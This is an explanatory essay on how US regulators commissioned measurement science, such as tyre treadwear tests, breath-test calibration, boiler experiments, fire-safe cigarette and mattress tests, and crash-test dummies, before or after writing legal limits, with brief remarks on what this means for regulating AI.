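# Paying for the test before requiring it: how regulators commission measurement science, and what that means for AI

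## What must a measurement do before a law can rest on it?

Many safety, pollution and energy laws depend on measurements. A law might cap the mercury in a factory's waste water, for example, and an agency enforces the cap by measuring. Somebody first has to work out how to take that measurement and how far to trust it. In the United States, regulators have often paid a public laboratory to do this work, sometimes years before they wrote a rule. That laboratory was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. In other cases a legislature ordered the rule first, and the agency found out afterwards how hard the measuring was. Governments that want to put legal requirements on advanced AI models now have to choose whether to develop the measurements or order the rules first.

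For car tyres, the legal requirement came before the test. In 1966 the US Congress gave the government two years to produce a uniform grading system so that buyers could compare tyres. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued a lasting rule only in 1975, after a consumer group had sued, and lawsuits by tyre makers then delayed it until 1979. The grade that mattered most to buyers was treadwear. Manufacturers tested it by driving their tyres in a convoy of cars for 6,400 miles over a course near San Angelo, Texas, and measuring how much tread they lost. Most results fell between 100 and 300 points, but manufacturers reported that retests of similar tyres could differ by up to 80 points. In 1983 NHTSA suspended treadwear grading because it thought the grades misled people.

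This account comes from *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the suspension. The judges accepted that the results scattered. But manufacturers had shown gaps of up to 110 points in the 1970s, when NHTSA was defending the same test in court, and the judges found that the agency had not explained why scatter it once tolerated had become intolerable. An earlier ruling had said the law required grades that were "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable". NHTSA restored the grading that December. The dispute was over whether a measurement was good enough for its purpose, and arguing about that properly requires words for the different ways a measurement can be bad.

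### The vocabulary

OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) defines metrology as the science of measurement and its application. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for measuring instruments. Thanks to metrology, a kilogram of flour is the same amount in two different shops.

A test procedure is the written set of steps, instruments and calculations for measuring compliance with a rule. The leaflet that comes with a home blood-pressure cuff is a simple example. The steps are to sit quietly for five minutes, rest the arm at heart height and press the button, and people who skip the five minutes tend to get a different reading. The San Angelo procedure similarly fixed the loading and speed of the cars and rotated drivers and tyres through the convoy, so that differences in the results would come from the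 tyres.

A limit is the test value that a product must not exceed, or must reach, to be lawful. A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the design to the manufacturer, so it depends more on measurement than a design rule does. An inspector can see whether a building has the second staircase that a design rule requires, but only a test can show whether a sofa would give off more heat in a fire than a performance standard allows.

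Repeatability is agreement between results when the same laboratory repeats the same test, as when you step on the bathroom scales three times in a minute and get the same weight each time. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French technical university AgroParisTech, lists the conditions as the same procedure, operators, equipment and place, over a short time. Reproducibility, which is usually harder to achieve, is agreement between results when different laboratories run the same test, as when the doctor's scales and the bathroom scales give the same weight.

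In *Statistical Analysis of Tire Treadwear Data*, Yarmus, Walter and Mengert (1985) estimated how much tyre grades vary between tests. Working for NHTSA at a government transport research centre, they analysed the agency's own tests of about 800 tyres. They found that the average grade of four identical tyres should shift by no more than 23% from one convoy to another run soon afterwards, at a 95% confidence level. The grades of two different tyres had to be more than 47 points apart before one could trust their order. These figures measure something between repeatability and reproducibility, since the course stayed the same while the weeks and the weather changed.

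Uncertainty is the range within which the true value probably lies, given what the measurer knows about the measurement. A plumber who promises to arrive between two and four, rather than at three, is stating uncertainty. Yarmus and colleagues proposed stating it on tyres, with either a grade such as 200 plus or minus 45 or a letter covering a band of scores.

A reference material is a sample with a known property that people use to check their instruments, such as the sachet of solution that comes with an aquarium owner's acidity meter. The accreditation body IAS (2022) defines a *certified* reference material as one that also has documents from an authoritative body giving the value and its uncertainty. The treadwear test used specially built control tyres in a similar way, running them in every convoy. If the control tyres wore faster than usual, the road or the weather was probably to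 blame, and the tester corrected the other tyres' results for this. In NHTSA's own tests, this correction removed more than half of the variability between convoys.

In an interlaboratory study, several laboratories test the same item to find out how far their results differ. Pooling old records from several manufacturers, as Yarmus and colleagues also did, is a poorer substitute because the tyres and conditions differed as well as the testers.

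Validity is how well a test result reflects the real-world harm or ability it stands for. A test can do well on every other term here and still lack validity. A written driving exam may give a candidate the same mark every time, in every test centre, but reveal little about how they brake on ice. The consumer group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made a similar complaint about the San Angelo course, which it thought was easier on tyres than ordinary driving. Keller, Steed and Bergman go further in their criticism of AI evaluations in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's AI testing centre. They write that many evaluations do not even state precisely what they measure.

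### Why a good research test can fail in court

A researcher who wants to know whether one rubber outlasts another can run fifty tyres in one laboratory and average the results, which cancels much of the scatter. A depth gauge that reads slightly high doesn't spoil the comparison, because it reads high for both rubbers. But when a measurement is used to enforce a law, the manufacturer measures a product in its own laboratory before selling it, the regulator may measure the same model in another, and the two must get the same answer because a fine or a recall depends on it. Whoever faces the penalty also has a strong reason to hire an expert to go through the procedure line by line.

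Doubts about a thermometer check undermined New Jersey's breath tests for drunk driving. To calibrate the machine, a technician heats an alcohol solution to about 34 degrees Celsius, the usual temperature of human breath, and uses a separate thermometer to confirm that the solution is within 0.2 degrees of that temperature. That thermometer's readings are traceable to NIST's standards, so their uncertainty is known. Prosecutors charged a state police coordinator with skipping the check. The state argued that the machine had plenty of other safeguards, including two temperature probes from its manufacturer, and that no other state using the machine required the extra thermometer.

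In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that results from breath-testing machines calibrated without a NIST-traceable thermometer were inadmissible. Nobody knew the uncertainty of the manufacturer's temperature probes, and the court did not need to find that any reading was wrong. The decision put in question samples from 20,667 people. More than 13,000 of those cases had already ended in findings of guilt, according to a later count by the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019).

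This looks harsh beside the tyre ruling, where the judges wanted to keep a test with a known and large scatter. The breath test was probably far more accurate, yet the judges threw results out. The difference lies in how the measurements were used. A treadwear grade is advice to a shopper, who is likely to be better off with a rough grade than with none, whereas a breath reading could be the only evidence behind a conviction. Courts have also applied a demanding standard to safety rules. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent a crash-protection rule back to NHTSA because the agency had specified the test dummy too loosely.

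### How scatter moves a limit

Suppose that any result above 100 fails and that a product's true value is 95, so the product is lawful. Suppose also that results from different laboratories follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on the true value. If the standard deviation is 5, the limit is one standard deviation above the true value, and the product fails about 16% of tests. If the standard deviation is 10, the limit is only half a standard deviation above, and the product fails about 31%. If the manufacturer and the regulator each test the product once, in different laboratories, they reach opposite verdicts about 27% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second.

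Most manufacturers would not accept those odds, so they build in a margin. To fail at most 2.5% of tests, a product's true value must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the limit of 100. That is about 90 when the standard deviation is 5 and about 80 when it is 10. Poor measurement therefore tightens the rule by about 10 or 20 points, even though nobody decided to change the legal limit.

Scatter also lets bad products pass. One with a true value of 105 is unlawful, but it passes 16% of tests in the first case and 31% in the second. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) calls the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A regulator can trade one for the other through its decision rule, the written statement of how it will allow for uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 10, it might decide to prosecute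 only when a result exceeds 120. A product exactly at the limit would then be prosecuted about one time in forty, but a product with a true value of 110 would avoid prosecution about five times in six. Better laboratory work reduces both risks, but someone still has to choose how to balance them, which OIML treats as a business or policy decision.

Repeating a test in the same laboratory reduces only the scatter within that laboratory. Suppose the standard deviation of 10 combines a scatter of 6 within any one laboratory with a scatter of 8 between laboratories (the squares, 36 and 64, add up to 100). Averaging four tests in the same laboratory halves the 6 to 3 but leaves the 8 unchanged, so the total falls only to about 8.5. To reduce it much further, the laboratories need a tighter procedure or a shared reference material that brings their results closer together.

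The D.C. Circuit noted that tyre makers consistently marked tyres below their test results, as the rules allowed, and by amounts that varied from one company to another. The arithmetic would lead one to expect much the same, and caution about retests was one good reason to do it, though perhaps not the only one. Because the amounts varied, a difference between two companies' grades partly reflected how far each had marked its tyres down.

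### From research to enforcement

Six steps usually lie between a worry about a hazard and an enforceable limit, and different people can pay for each.

| Step | What comes out of it | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the quantity | A decision on what to measure, such as tread lost per mile | The regulator, unless the legislature has already chosen |
| Write the method | A test procedure and any reference materials | The regulator, often through a contract with a measurement institute; or an independent standards body |
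| Compare laboratories | Figures for repeatability and reproducibility | A measurement institute or the regulator, with industry laboratories covering their own tests |
| Set the limit | The legal number and the decision rule | The regulator |
| Enforce | Routine results, check tests, penalties | Industry for routine tests; the regulator for checks |
| Revise | A corrected procedure or a new limit | The regulator, often with industry data |

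Police speed radar went through the early steps in roughly this order and then stopped. In August 1977, before the public controversy began, NHTSA engaged the National Bureau of Standards to write performance standards for speed-measuring devices. In April 1979, after nine days of testimony, a judge in Dade County, Florida, ruled that the reliability of radar, as police were then using it, was not established beyond reasonable doubt. NHTSA asked the Bureau to test the six models from that hearing. NHTSA's *Police Traffic Radar* reported mixed results. A citizens' band radio in the same car disturbed nearly all the units, and some could count the patrol car's own motion as part of the target's speed. The Bureau still concluded that a skilled operator with a properly installed unit could rely on the readings, but it had tested only one or two units of each model and warned against generalising.

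A study committee of the North Carolina General Assembly postponed its meetings on radar until the federal results came in. The Bureau delivered draft standards in November 1980, and NHTSA proposed them as a rule in January 1981 and received nineteen comments. The agency then dropped the rule because it decided it could get the same benefits without a regulation. It published the text as *Model Performance Specifications for Police Traffic Radar Devices* (1982), which states could adopt or ignore. The research was useful without a federal requirement, and paying for a method early did not commit the agency to a limit.

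Who pays for a test matters most when the payer has a stake in the result. Tyre manufacturers ran the treadwear tests on their own products, which NHTSA estimated cost around $10 million a year, while the agency bought the control tyres and ran check tests on the same course. In New Jersey, the missing thermometer was the only temperature instrument in the calibration that the machine's manufacturer had neither made nor calibrated, and the special master who heard the evidence gave weight to that.

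A test may need revision even when everyone follows the procedure, because the procedure itself can go wrong. NHTSA's treadwear test set the official wear rate of each new batch of control tyres by running them alongside the previous batch, so an error in one batch's rate would carry into every later one. The rate fell from 4.44 for the first batch in 1975 to 1.34 for the batch of 1995. Testers corrected other tyres' wear in proportion to that rate, so a lower rate meant less apparent wear and a higher grade. NHTSA considered the weather, ageing in storage and calculation mistakes as possible causes, and began wrapping the control tyres in polyethylene bags. In *Consumer Information Regulations* (1996), the agency froze the rate at 1.34 to stop the grades from climbing. Several tyre makers supported the freeze, but every group that commented on treadwear still called the test inadequate.

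## How did governments come to pay for tests before requiring them?

In the United States, the practice began with steamboats, seventy years before the National Bureau of Standards existed. In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* burst as the boat was leaving Memphis, and about sixty people died. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to report on how to prevent such accidents. Ingham hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them, saying explosions were none of the government's business.

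Meanwhile the Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and scientists in Philadelphia, had set up its own committee on boilers. It could not afford experiments, so it planned to send questionnaires instead. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper that August and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist who took charge, listed experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham approved them. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994).

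### What the Treasury's money bought

One subcommittee studied how steam behaved. It built a 14-inch glass boiler and a larger iron one, both fitted with thermometers and gauges, and tested steamboat men's theories about why boilers burst. One theory was that when a boiler ran low, fresh water pumped into the overheated steam would turn to steam at once and burst the boiler. In the experiments the pressure fell, and it fell further as more water went in. Another theory was that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. The experimenters showed that it did not. Many people also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, but when the subcommittee slowly raised the pressure in a boiler in an abandoned quarry, it still exploded.

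A second subcommittee, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. Nobody in America had done such work before, so Johnson also had to build the testing machine.

The Institute also examined safety devices, including the fusible alloy plugs that French law required on steamboat boilers. The alloy was chosen to melt at a set temperature and let the steam out. The experimenters found that steam pressure forced some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the plugs less reliable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube, where it would be exposed to the heat but not the pressure.

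The programme took almost seven years. The Institute sent Congress its report on explosions in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspection and certification, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

### How little the 1838 act used

Congress did not act on the reports at first. In January 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, the Senate passed a steamboat bill, but the House held out until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed at least 120 people. In July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act followed the Institute's outline, with inspections, certificates and penalties, but used hardly any of the measurements. An inspector had to examine a boiler every six months and certify his "opinion whether said boilers are sound and fit for use". Congress prescribed no test and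 set no maximum pressure. The owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and Langlois and colleagues point out that inspectors had no other income from the job.

In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported on how the law was working. Some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, taking the master's word instead. The committee thought that even an honest inspector could not judge a boiler by looking at it, because iron plates of the same thickness and apparent quality could differ in strength by a factor of seven or eight, and rivets could hide weaknesses. The only workable check was a hydrostatic test, which means filling the boiler with cold water and pumping up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this way leaks or splits instead of exploding. Inspectors rarely if ever ran this test, because the law did not require it.

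The same report suggests that the research had not spread far. The committee attributed most explosions on the western rivers to water washing back over red-hot metal and flashing into steam, which is close to the theory that the Franklin Institute had tested and rejected. The Institute had printed only 500 copies of its study, apart from the instalments in its own journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as the point when a wider public could learn why boilers burst.

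By then Congress had also ordered more experiments. In 1843, five years after inspections began, it told the Secretary of the Navy to appoint three examiners to find out by experiment whether hydrostatic pressure "or what other plan" was best for testing boilers under the inspection laws, and what limits the law should set on steam pressure. Inspectors needed both answers to inspect boilers properly.

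### What the 1852 act took up

In 1852 Congress replaced the inspector's opinion with a procedure based on a standard boiler, 42 inches in diameter and made of good iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick. When new, this boiler was allowed a working pressure of at most 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to rate every other high-pressure boiler by its strength relative to the standard. They also had to test each boiler every year with cold water at one and a half times its working pressure, so the standard boiler had to withstand 165 pounds.

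The act did not say how to make the comparison, but for a simple cylinder it is easy. The pressure a thin cylinder can hold rises in proportion to the thickness of the plate and falls in proportion to the diameter. A 48-inch boiler made of the same plate would be rated at 110 × 42/48, or about 96 pounds, and the inspector would test it at about 144. An inspector who departed from the rules had to give the reason in the certificate.

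The act covered several of the Institute's subjects, including gauges, iron quality, a reliable water supply and fusible alloys. Its requirement for the alloys went beyond what measurement could then support. The alloy on a boat's outer boilers had to melt at the highest working pressure allowed, and the alloy on the inner ones at a pressure ten pounds higher. At 110 pounds, an extra ten pounds raises the temperature of steam by only about six degrees Fahrenheit. So the law depended on someone being able to make an alloy that melted reliably within a few degrees of the intended temperature.

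Nobody could yet do so on the scale needed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on the episode, reports that the Treasury Department chose the Evans safety guard to hold the alloy and had installed it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The chemist James Booth started experimenting on an accurate alloy in 1854, two years after the act. The engineers who had to work with the guards called them "intolerable nuisances", and the device had disappeared by the early 1860s.

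The rest of the act seems to have worked better. The standard account, historian John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", presents the two acts as the country's slow recognition that self-interest would not keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues disputed part of this. They counted explosions on the western rivers per mile travelled by passengers and crew, and found that travel had been getting safer all along. Explosions fell from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 6 in 1851, the year before the stronger law.

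They then estimated how each act changed this trend, allowing for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 act made no detectable difference. After 1852, explosions were about 65% lower than the trend would predict, and deaths about 83% lower. The effect vanished when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the date of the change, which is evidence that the law helped. But better pumps, which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was docked, were spreading in the same years and may explain some of the drop. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research improved safety more than the rules did. That is possible, but their calculations don't measure the effect of the research.

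The two acts make a fairly clean comparison because both relied on inspectors, but only the later one gave them a test and a number.

### A laboratory that does not regulate

Ingham had found his laboratory by reading a newspaper. Congress gave the government a permanent one in 1901, when it founded the National Bureau of Standards. The country's measurement system had fallen behind those of Britain and Germany, which NIST describes as a major handicap for American industry at the time. The Bureau soon took on other work, and by 1914 it virtually had to rewrite the list of functions Congress had given it, according to *Founding the National Bureau of Standards*, part of NIST's official history.

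The Bureau did not become a regulator, and NIST (2001) still described itself as a non-regulatory agency. IFP, a think tank that has campaigned for a charitable foundation to support NIST, counts the agency's standing with industry as a trusted and neutral convener among its main strengths. Manufacturers might prefer to give their products and data to a laboratory that cannot fine them.

Typically, an agency or Congress asks for a test method, NIST develops and publishes it, mostly with public money, and someone else decides whether to set a limit. NIST cannot make anyone use the method, as was the case with police radar. Three kinds of household product show how long the decision to set a limit can take and who ends up making it.

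### Home appliances

The request came from the White House and then from Congress. *Voluntary Labeling Program for Household Appliances and Equipment to Effect Energy Conservation* (McGuire and Vadelund, 1975) reported on a scheme that the government set up after a presidential directive of April 1973. Manufacturers could choose to label their appliances with the energy they used. In December 1975 Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which gave the work a legal basis and divided it. According to NIST's *Methods for Testing and Rating the Performance of Heating and Air Conditioning Systems*, the Bureau would develop the test procedures, the Department of Energy (DOE) would set the standards and the Federal Trade Commission would run the labeling.

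The 1975 act called for voluntary efficiency targets for thirteen kinds of appliance (Hodges, 2021). The government was to consider a mandatory standard only if manufacturers seemed unlikely to meet a target by 1980. In 1978 Congress stopped waiting and ordered mandatory standards.

Some of the tests existed by then. The Federal Energy Administration, DOE's predecessor, issued the final test procedure for water heaters in October 1977. Almost forty years later, *AHRI supplemental comments* (Stanonik, 2016), a filing for the manufacturers' trade association, still included a copy for reference.

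The hard part of a test like this is deciding what pattern of hot water use to assume. Heating a tank once is easy to measure, but the yearly cost also depends on how much water a family draws and how much heat leaks out overnight. A later version of the procedure used six equal draws, an hour apart, totaling 64.3 gallons, and then left the heater standing for the rest of the day, though hardly any household uses hot water that way. The law requires a test that represents average use without being unduly burdensome to run, and those two aims are in tension.

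New products also forced changes to test methods. A heat pump water heater takes heat from the air around it, so it performs differently in warm and cold rooms. *Energy Test Method Development for Electric Heat Pump Water Heaters* (Wan, 1980), written at the Bureau for DOE and one of its laboratories, proposed new definitions, test conditions, measurements and calculations for these heaters.

Congress also wrote into law that DOE generally may not set a new or stricter standard for a product that has no test procedure, except for dishwashers, clothes washers, clothes dryers and kitchen ranges. If DOE later changes a procedure in a way that alters the measured efficiency, it has to adjust the standard to match. Otherwise, a new test could tighten or loosen the limits without anyone deciding to, much as the drifting control tyres inflated the treadwear grades.

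A test procedure did not guarantee that a standard would follow. In the early 1980s the Department of Energy (DOE) concluded that most appliances needed no standard, but the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in 1985. Congress then set standards itself. DOE's *History and Impacts* dates the first national minimum standards to a 1987 act, which also gave DOE a timetable for later ones. The water heater standards took effect in 1990, more than twelve years after the test procedure. The programme now covers over 60 categories of equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Energy's Appliance and Equipment Standards Program*. Shoppers mostly know it from the yellow labels on new appliances, and *NIST and the Yellow Sticker Conspiracy*, a light-hearted page from NIST, credits the agency with the measurements behind them.

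### Cigarettes that go out

A cigarette dropped on a sofa can smoulder for half an hour before the sofa catches fire. In 1979 a fire that started this way killed a family of seven in Westwood, Massachusetts, and their congressman, Joe Moakley, began pressing for a cigarette less likely to start fires. The Cigarette Safety Act of 1984 set up a study group to find out whether such a cigarette was possible, but did not require manufacturers to make one. The group's members came from government, the tobacco and furniture industries and the fire services, and the Bureau did much of the laboratory work. In 1987 the group reported that a safer cigarette was technically feasible. Cigarettes with less densely packed tobacco, a smaller circumference or less porous paper set fire to furniture less often.

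Congress then paid for the measurement. The Fire Safe Cigarette Act of 1990 directed NIST to develop a standard test, and in 1993 NIST published two. In one, the tester lays a lit cigarette on a small mock cushion of fabric over padding and records whether the cushion ignites. In the other, the tester lays the cigarette on a stack of filter papers, which draw heat away from it, and records whether it burns to the end. NIST had several laboratories run both tests, and their results agreed about as well as different laboratories' results do on fire tests that were already in legal use.

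No federal limit followed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods, has no authority over tobacco, and Congress did not set a limit. New York State passed a law in 2000 ordering its fire officials to write a rule for cigarettes. In 2002 ASTM, a private standards body, published the filter-paper method as a standard, E2187. From June 2004, every brand sold in New York had to pass the test. The laboratory tests 40 cigarettes on ten layers of filter paper, and no more than ten of them (25%) may burn their full length. Other states copied the rule, and by 2011 it was in force in all fifty. Most manufacturers complied by adding thin bands of less porous paper, which slow the burning when nobody is puffing.

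Because the test uses only 40 cigarettes, chance affects whether a brand passes. If each cigarette of a brand has a 15% chance of burning to the end, the brand passes about 97% of the time. At a true rate of 25%, which is the limit, it passes about 58% of the time, and at 40% it still passes about 4% of the time. New York also required each laboratory to show that its repeat results would fall within 19 percentage points of one another 95% of the time. Chance alone produces almost exactly that much scatter for a brand on the limit, so the rule leaves practically no room for careless laboratory work.

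Tobacco companies argued that NIST's test materials, such as filter paper, were a poor guide to real furniture. Only evidence from actual fires could show whether the test was valid, and that evidence came after the rule. Alpert and colleagues (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2014) studied accidental home fires in Massachusetts, where the requirement began in 2008, and found that the odds that a cigarette was the cause fell by 28%. In the same year, Yau and Marshall (*Injury Epidemiology*) compared states before and after their laws and associated the laws with a 19% lower rate of death from all home fires. That 19% looks too large. Smoking caused roughly a quarter of home-fire deaths, so a 19% fall in the total would mean that about three-quarters of smoking-related deaths had disappeared. Smoking was also declining over the period. The test probably does track the hazard, but how closely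 is still unsettled.

### Burning mattresses

Since 1973 a federal rule had required mattresses to resist a smouldering cigarette, but it did not cover open flames. When a child with a lighter sets fire to the sheets, the burning bedding exposes the mattress to flames from above and from the side at once. In the late 1990s the mattress industry's safety body, the Sleep Products Safety Council, helped pay NIST to develop a test for this kind of fire.

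NIST researchers measured how much heat burning bedclothes deliver to a mattress, and for how long, and designed a pair of gas burners to imitate them. Real sheets and blankets would have given erratic results, because no two sets burn alike. One burner applies flame to the top of the mattress for 70 seconds and the other to the side for 50. The laboratory watches the mattress for half an hour from the start of the test.

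It measures the heat that the fire gives off. A hood collects the smoke, and instruments record how much oxygen the fire has used. This works because nearly all common materials release about 13.1 megajoules (MJ) of heat for each kilogram of oxygen they consume, as Clayton Huggett, a Bureau scientist, established in 1980. A fire of 200 kilowatts (kW) therefore uses about 15 grams of oxygen a second. A fire in an ordinary bedroom must reach about 1,000 kW before the whole room bursts into flame.

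California adopted the test first, for mattresses made from January 2005, and the CPSC followed with a national rule that took effect in July 2007. In between, the industry sponsored an interlaboratory study. Both governments used the same burners and the same peak limit of 200 kW, but California allowed 25 MJ of heat in the first ten minutes and the CPSC only 15 MJ. The limit on total heat is much tighter than the peak limit, because a fire burning steadily at 200 kW would release 120 MJ in ten minutes, while 15 MJ is an average of 25 kW. The CPSC wanted to give people time to get out. It estimated that the rule would prevent 240 to 270 deaths a year once households had replaced their old mattresses.

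Industry funding of a safety test invites suspicion, and the council had an obvious interest in a single national test that mattresses could pass. But the council was paying for a test method, and once the method was public, California and the CPSC could each set their own limit. The CPSC set a stricter one than California had.

### Driving decisions

NIST is now doing the same kind of groundwork for self-driving cars. Its spring 2026 project page, *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, describes a plan to measure whether a vehicle's software makes good decisions, such as when to brake or change lanes. Existing methods record whether a crash happened, which is a rough guide to the quality of those decisions because a car can avoid a crash by luck or have one that no driver could have prevented.

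The project connects the driving software to CARLA, an open-source simulator. The simulator sends the software data about a virtual road, and the software sends back steering and braking commands. Manufacturers don't have to show anyone their code. NIST is working with the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to choose the scenarios, partly from NHTSA's records of real crashes. It will use a physical research vehicle to check that the simulated measurements apply to real vehicles.

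The evaluation has four levels. At the first and simplest, NIST tracks quantities such as time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. At the second, it runs the simulation forward to predict how the situation will probably end. At the third, it replays the scenario with other possible actions and compares what the car did with the best of them. At the fourth, it looks for patterns across many scenarios, such as a car repeatedly braking too late when merging.

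NIST leaves the pass mark to regulators and industry, as it did with cigarettes and mattresses. The third level makes that division harder to maintain, because NIST itself will define the best available action. For example, braking hard might protect a pedestrian but risk a collision from behind. Ranking it above a gentler stop means judging whose risk counts for more, and a regulator that adopts the method also adopts that judgement. The plan includes proposing the measures to ISO and SAE, which write technical standards for the car industry, so outsiders should have a chance to argue about the judgement before any legal limit depends on it.

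## How did the crash-test dummy become a legal instrument?

NIST can let others set the pass mark for driving software partly because no law yet depends on its simulator. In the early 1970s, by contrast, NHTSA wrote a crash-test dummy into a safety standard while the engineers who had specified it still considered it a research tool, and a court sent the rule back.

### Finding out what hurts people in crashes

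Hugh De Haven survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know how. In a 1942 paper on people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet, he concluded that the body can briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across the body rather than along it. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbags written with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the paper led to a wartime research project on crash injuries at Cornell Medical School, which continued after the war with private money.

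The Cornell researchers helped the Indiana State Police record what had injured people in car crashes. A 1952 report on these records linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown out of the car. Most of those killed inside the car were killed by doors, steering assemblies or windshields. Manufacturers began fitting safety latches after a 1954 report connected deaths with doors that had burst open. By 1955 Ford and Chrysler were paying for the Cornell research alongside the Public Health Service and the Army, and General Motors joined in 1957. Meanwhile John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, was testing how much deceleration animals and human volunteers could survive.

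William Haddon, a public health doctor, built on this work. He and a colleague, James Goddard, argued that people are injured in the "second collision", when they hit the inside of the car. They also favoured automatic protection, because public health agencies had found automatic measures much more effective than ones that need people's constant cooperation. Haddon became the first head of the safety agency that grew out of the 1966 National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.

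The act required every safety standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later issued a ruling that depended on those words, *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). It quoted a House committee's explanation that measurement, not opinion, had to settle whether a car complied. The Cornell method could not do that for a new model because it relied on injuries that had already happened, so manufacturers needed a stand-in for the driver.

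### How a dummy turns a crash into numbers

A dummy imitates the size, weight and movement of a human body. Laboratory staff seat it in a car and run the car into a fixed barrier. In the early versions of Standard 208, NHTSA's rule on protecting occupants, the car hit the barrier at 30 miles an hour. An accelerometer in the dummy's head records how sharply the head slows from moment to moment, and other instruments take readings from the chest and legs. A formula called an injury criterion reduces each record to a single number, which the regulator can compare with a limit.

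For the head, the formula is the head injury criterion (HIC), which dates from a change NHTSA made to Standard 208 in 1972:

HIC = maximum over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × (mean acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are any two moments during the crash, in seconds, and acceleration is in multiples of gravity (g). The calculation covers every possible interval and takes the highest result. The power of 2.5 makes a hard blow count for much more than a gentle one, roughly in line with laboratory evidence on how long a skull can withstand a given acceleration without fracturing.

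Suppose the head slows at a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds. Sixty to the power of 2.5 is about 27,885, and multiplying that by 0.036 gives a score of about 1,004. The limit was 1,000 for many years, so this car just fails. At 57 g the score is about 883, and the car passes. Airbags looked so promising because they stop the head more gradually. If an airbag doubles the stopping time and halves the acceleration, the score falls by about 65%.

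The same power magnifies any error in the reading. A 5% drop, from 60 g to 57 g, cut the score by 12%. If two laboratories ran identical crashes and their dummies gave head readings 10% apart, at 57 g and 62.7 g, the scores would be 883 and 1,121, and one laboratory would pass a car that the other failed. A legal limit on this score therefore works only if every dummy behaves alike.

### The dummy in Standard 208

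The first version of Standard 208, in 1967, required seat belts, but few people wore them. According to evidence in the *Chrysler* case, use was 20 to 30% for lap belts and 1 to 5% for lap and shoulder belts together. In July 1969 the government announced that it was considering airbags, and over the next two years NHTSA developed this into a requirement for "passive" protection, from systems that work without any action by the occupants. The requirement was formally a performance standard, but the manufacturers argued that only an airbag could meet it. From August 1975 every new car would have to keep dummies within the injury limits in frontal, angled and side crashes, and keep them inside the car when it rolled over.

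NHTSA used J963, a recommended practice from the engineers' society SAE, to specify the dummy. Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of car importers challenged the standard in court.

They lost most of the case. They argued mainly that NHTSA could not require technology that was not yet ready to install. The Sixth Circuit answered that Congress had wanted the agency to push the industry to develop new technology, and that otherwise the government could require only improvements that manufacturers had already chosen to make. The court also noted that General Motors had announced plans to make passive protection standard on its 1975 cars. It left the agency to decide whether airbags were better than belts.

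The court sided with the manufacturers on the dummy. It took "objective" to mean that a test must be able to produce identical results under exactly the same conditions, and that instrument readings must determine whether a car complies. The J963 dummy failed this standard in several ways. Its neck could be very stiff or very flexible and still meet the specification, which changed the forces on the head. The procedure for checking how far the chest gave way under load was so loose that two dummies that met the specification could record very different chest decelerations. The head specification also allowed differences in construction that could change the readings of the accelerometer inside.

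Much of the evidence came from people with no reason to side with the manufacturers. In May 1971, SAE's own dummy subcommittee recorded that J963 was meant for a research tool, was written in general terms and could serve "only" as a guide. That September, NHTSA's Safety Systems Laboratory, formerly part of the National Bureau of Standards, reported that J963 did not describe the dummy well enough. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory also called for a fuller specification, though it thought existing dummies could be somewhat repeatable.

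NHTSA never claimed that the dummy was fully objective, and warned when it first proposed J963 that the results might not be "totally reproducible". It defended the choice by saying that the dummy was the best available and that better specifications were on the way. It also promised not to act on a failed government test if the manufacturer's own test had passed and the difference came from the dummies. The court called this promise illusory, because officials would have to judge for themselves whether the dummies had caused the difference.

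The court held that the government could force car makers to invent a safety device, but that the companies could not "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device" to measure it. One of the three judges dissented. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had warned that striking down the standard over its dummy would let a minor part defeat the whole. The court replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part of the standard, and that the hardware was secondary and up to manufacturers.

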